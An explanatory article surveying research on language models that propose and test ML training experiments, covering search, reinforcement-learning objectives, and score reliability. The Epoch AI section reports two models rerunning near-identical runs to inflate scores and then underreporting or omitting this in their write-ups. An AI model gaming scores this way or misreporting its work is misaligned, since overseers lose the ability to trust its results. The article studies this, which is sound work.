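In their system, a language model gets a working program and proposes ways to improve it, in ordinary language. For each proposal, an automated executor has a model write ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version can't be applied to the original program, the executor gives the model the error, and the model can revise that version up to twice. The executor takes the first version that can be applied, finds free GPUs (the processors that train AI models), runs the experiment and returns the score.

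The first task is to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a separate set of problems within a fixed training time.

The second task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Si and colleagues instead gave every experiment the same 25 minutes of training and scored each proposal by 1/loss. They measured the time to the target loss only for the best recipe. During development, some proposals had let the model see the tokens it had to predict, so the researchers froze the evaluation settings and had the model predict one token at a time in the final test.

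Whether a proposal runs depends partly on which model writes the code. On the first task, 84 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 implemented them.

### Searching without changing the model

Evolutionary search puts earlier results in the model's prompt without changing the model. In the first round, the model writes 50 proposals for the first task or 80 for the second. In later rounds, it writes some proposals by combining and varying those that beat the original program. For the rest, it is given a random sample of earlier proposals and told to suggest something different. The two kinds start out equal in number, and the share that refines successful proposals then grows.

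The researchers ran ten rounds with each of three models. The table shows the best result from any of them.

| | First task: accuracy | Second task: training time |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best proposal from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human solution to the first task came from a Stanford course that assigned the same task with the same time limit. The search beat the best student by only 0.6 points, and it chose its winner from about 500 proposals using the same accuracy score, so the lead could be luck. On the second task, the speedrun's record holder was more than nine times as fast as the search's best recipe.

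On the second task, GPT-5 found better recipes when it saw the results than when it wrote the same number of proposals without feedback. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over the rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early. On the first task, Sonnet found the winning approach by the second round. It removed GRPO's clipping, the limit on how far one group of answers can change the model, and then tuned the settings.

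### Training on the results

Si and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. The model received the same prompt every round and wrote a group of 256 proposals for the first task or 128 for the second. Each experiment on the second task used eight GPUs, so testing a whole group at once took 1,024 GPUs. A proposal that failed to run scored zero.

On the first task, average accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds. On the second, the average of 1/loss rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best proposal in each round did not clearly improve on either task.

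Even after training, the average proposal scored worse than the original program, which had an accuracy of 48.0 percent on the first task and a 1/loss of 0.307 on the second. The averages could also have risen because more proposals ran, without any proposal getting better. On the second task, if every proposal that ran had matched the original program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63 percent of proposals ran, and an average of 0.246 would mean that 80 percent did.

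This doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the search used Claude models and GPT-5, which are much stronger than Qwen3-30B. But reinforcement learning had many more attempts, with about 10,000 proposals tested on the first task, compared with 500 for each model's search.

### Why the proposals became simple

At the start of training on the second task, 51 of the 128 proposals were one of two simple changes. By the end, 119 of 128 were. One change replaces a layer that rescales the numbers inside the network with a similar one. The other averages the model's weights over several points in training. Averaging is a sensible idea, and Opus's best recipe included it, but proposing it again doesn't improve a recipe that already has it.

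The scores gave the model a strong reason to be cautious. On the second task, the original program earns 0.307, the best recipe from the search earns 0.318 and a failed run earns nothing. A failure therefore costs about 27 times as much as the best recipe gains. If an idea as good as that recipe runs with probability p, it has a higher average reward than changing nothing only if

p × 0.318 > 0.307,

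which means that it has to run more than 96 percent of the time. On the first task, where accuracy can rise from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, the equivalent figure is 69 percent.

More complex ideas were probably less likely to run. During the first 20 rounds, proposals that followed the longest reasoning failed more often than those that followed the shortest. The model's reasoning became much shorter as training went on, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes reasoning longer.

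Collapse can happen even without failed runs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), the argument is that training reinforces outcomes more strongly when the model already produces them more often. GRPO can similarly crowd out a rarer correct method in mathematics. Both papers propose adjusting rewards to correct for how common an outcome is.

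Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the first task. Adding earlier proposals and their results to the prompt made no clear difference. A bonus for length kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the reward stopped rising. A penalty for resembling the previous round's proposals kept the new ones varied, but they did not score much better than those in the main experiment. The researchers stopped all three attempts early, so longer runs might have turned out differently.

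*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a search system whose instructions allow at most one of its parallel workers to make an incremental change and require the others to try a different mechanism.

Trehan and Chopra used this project in testing whether models choose the same next steps as researchers. The researchers chose to build a better executor, and so did GPT-OSS 120B. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the learning objective, on the grounds that over 90 percent of the proposals already ran. Si and colleagues suggest both, and either could help. A better executor makes an ambitious idea more likely to run, and a different objective can lower the chance of running that the idea needs for training to favor it.

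### The average and the best of many

Researchers can discard the ideas that fail and keep the best one, so the average quality of ideas is often the wrong target for research. Suppose every proposal from a cautious model makes a program 2 percent faster, while each proposal from a bold model has a one in ten chance of making it 10 percent faster and otherwise does nothing. The table shows the average speed-up from the best proposal.

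| Proposals tried | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 9.9% |

Training on average reward favours the cautious model, although the bold one is better for anyone who can afford three experiments.

GPT-5's proposals in the search on the second task show a similar pattern. Those that only adjusted existing settings had an average loss of 3.254, while those that required new code had a much worse average of 3.894. But the best proposal with new code reached 3.170, compared with 3.195 for the best adjustment. Proposals with new code also had more chances to produce the best result, since they made up 85 percent of the total.

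### Training for the best result

Several groups have designed objectives that reward the best of k attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces their development from training on pass@k, where an attempt is either right or wrong, to max@k, which covers scores of any size:

max@k = E[max(r₁, …, rₖ)].

One way to train for this is to credit each attempt with the amount by which it beats the best of the others. If four proposals earn 0, 2, 2 and 10, the last gets a credit of 8 and the others get none, so the failure is penalised no more than the two modest successes. GRPO would compare all four with their average of 3.5 and penalise the failure most.

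Another option, called the entropic objective, counts high rewards disproportionately. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives it in the form

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward of an attempt. As β approaches zero, this becomes the average reward, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. In the example above, the cautious model is worth 2 at any setting. The bold model is worth 1 when β is close to zero, 2.5 when it is 0.2 and 7.7 when it is 1.

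In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used this objective to train a model on a single problem, aiming to find one excellent solution. They found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small β gave too weak a signal later, when improvements were harder to find. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore adjusts β during training. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, chosen partly by the best result each has led to rather than the average.

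The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, which cost about $500 per problem. One of its GPU programs ran in 2,198 microseconds, less than half the 4,531 microseconds of the best human entry. It also slightly improved the best known bound on a mathematical problem posed by Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a programming contest, it beat the best human score by 65 points out of about 567,000.

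These are real discoveries, but the model was searching for solutions to fixed problems that a program could score precisely. The training is also meant only to solve the problem at hand, not to teach the model to choose better ideas elsewhere. No one seems to have published a test of any of these best-of-many objectives on open-ended research proposals like those of Si and colleagues.

Such a test could face two difficulties. *CURIO* (2026) warns that emphasising high rewards may reduce exploration of directions that look poor at first but are promising. The other difficulty is noise, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. If repeated runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above their average, even if the proposed change does nothing. A model trained on the best score could learn to propose experiments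 whose results vary widely.

### Improving both the average and the best

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, later trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Training improved both the average proposal and the best of a few proposals, although the objective was not designed to improve the best. Testing every proposal would have taken more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million, so the researchers had GPT-6 Sol predict each result after reading records of real experiments.

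The system, LM2LM, started with 100 real results. Three times during training, the researchers carried out the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records, for a total of 200 real experiments. The reward included a bonus for proposals unlike the others in the group, and it ranked repeated proposals below all new ones that could run.

The researchers then had each model write four proposals for each of 60 situations from tasks kept out of training, and ran them all. The table shows how much the proposals lowered the loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

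| Model | Average of four | Best of four | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 27B model | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| Same model, imitating successful proposals | −23.0 | 9.7 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% |
| Same 27B model after LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

The untrained model's average was much lower than GPT-6 Sol's, but its best proposal was better, so the choice between them depends on the number of experiments that can be run. Imitating successful proposals, a form of success conditioning, lowered the average. Success conditioning is guaranteed not to lower the average if the data is unlimited and the fit is perfect, but here the model had at most 300 examples.

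After LM2LM, the average had risen by 25 and the best of four by 12, so the proposals had become more alike in quality. Four proposals per situation are too few to show whether the best of 128 would also have improved. Several differences from Si and colleagues' experiment could explain why the best result rose. One was the bonus for variety. Another was that the penalty for a failed proposal was no larger than the reward for the largest possible gain, so an excellent idea had to run only about half the time to score better on average than a change with no effect. The model that wrote the code, GPT-6 Astra, was also newer.

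The occasional real experiments were essential. With only the original 100 records, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72 to 37 percent during training, which is worse than guessing. For one family of models, GPT-6 Sol overrated a change to the method that updates a model's weights. The model in training then made this change in 79 percent of its proposals for that family, up from 30 percent. When the researchers tested the change and added the poor results to the records, the share fell to 8 percent.

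*Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) trained a model on a wider range of questions. AI agents turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into tasks that a program can run and score. An idea scores 0 if it performs as well as the paper's own method, and 100 if it beats that method by the average amount that a group of leading models' results differed from it, in either direction. An 8-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate 1,000 ideas from earlier attempts, and then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the measured results of 1,500 ideas. It was tested on ten papers kept out of training, with GPT-5.6 Sol implementing its ideas. Its median score rose from 41 to 84 after imitation and to 106 after reinforcement learning.

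Imitation accounts for 43 of the 65 points, probably because the small model was copying ideas from stronger ones. The model seems to have gained the other 22 by learning from measured results, but ten papers is a small sample, and the researchers note that a good idea can fail by chance.

### A comparison with a human invention

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

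Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training slower. After adjusting for the extra time, the figure was 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. Noise can inflate the best score from repeated runs, so that score needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

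The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably described the human method, but neither model matched it, so lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several poor results.

The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is demanding. Many research groups have made a large number of attempts, most of which nobody would choose for such a test, and the human method is one of the successes. Each model's single project was therefore compared with something closer to the best of many human projects than to an average one. The same is true of the speedrun record and, on a smaller scale, the best student in the Stanford course.

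### What a fast score leaves out

A quick experiment tests one version of an idea in one setting, so a good idea can fail it. In Si and colleagues' search, Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for varied answers, which resembles a recently published method. One version scored 19.2 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for the original program. The published method may work only with other settings or a better implementation. Under the instructions in *Stateless Language Agents*, a valid failed test is evidence against an idea but not proof that every version of it will fail.

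A quick experiment can also favour an idea that works only on a small scale. Sonnet's best proposal removed GRPO's clipping, which is meant to keep training stable. Removing it may be harmless in a short run on a small model but damaging in a long run on a large one. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best recipes worked with larger models or other data, and they list this first among the study's limitations.

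Larger experiments take far more compute. One experiment on Si and colleagues' second task takes about 3.3 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a project building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists a task with models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters that needs 18,432 GPU-hours per run, as much as about 5,500 of the small experiments. A developer could test thousands of ideas at a small scale and only the best few at a larger scale, but would miss any idea that helps only large models.

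Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that judgment learned from small experiments can carry over to different models. When they left the Qwen3 family out of training, the trained model's proposals for that family still lowered the loss by an average of 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.004 for the untrained model's. This result doesn't show that the judgment carries over to models as large as those of the leading companies.

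In all of these projects, people or an automated system chose the question and the measure of success before the model proposed anything. In Scientist World, each task comes with files specifying the question, what should improve and the kinds of change allowed. Its selection process excluded papers whose main contribution was a theory, a dataset or a single finding, and favoured those that took few resources to reproduce. A model trained on such tasks can learn which methods to try, but gets no practice at deciding which questions are worth pursuing.

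Letting the model choose among the tasks wouldn't solve this. A score of 100 on Scientist World's scale means that an improvement is large compared with other models' attempts at the same task. The score doesn't measure whether the task matters, so a model free to choose would learn to pick tasks on which large gains are easy. Citation rewards reflect importance a little better, since other researchers have to care enough about the work to cite it, but they bring back the delays and the influence of prestige.

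*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that a system's score can rise because it searches better or because it exploits the gap between the score and true quality, and that you can't tell which from a leaderboard. Testing on fresh data and larger models can expose part of that gap. But no experiment on the second task could show whether training a 124-million-parameter model faster was the best use of 1,024 GPUs.
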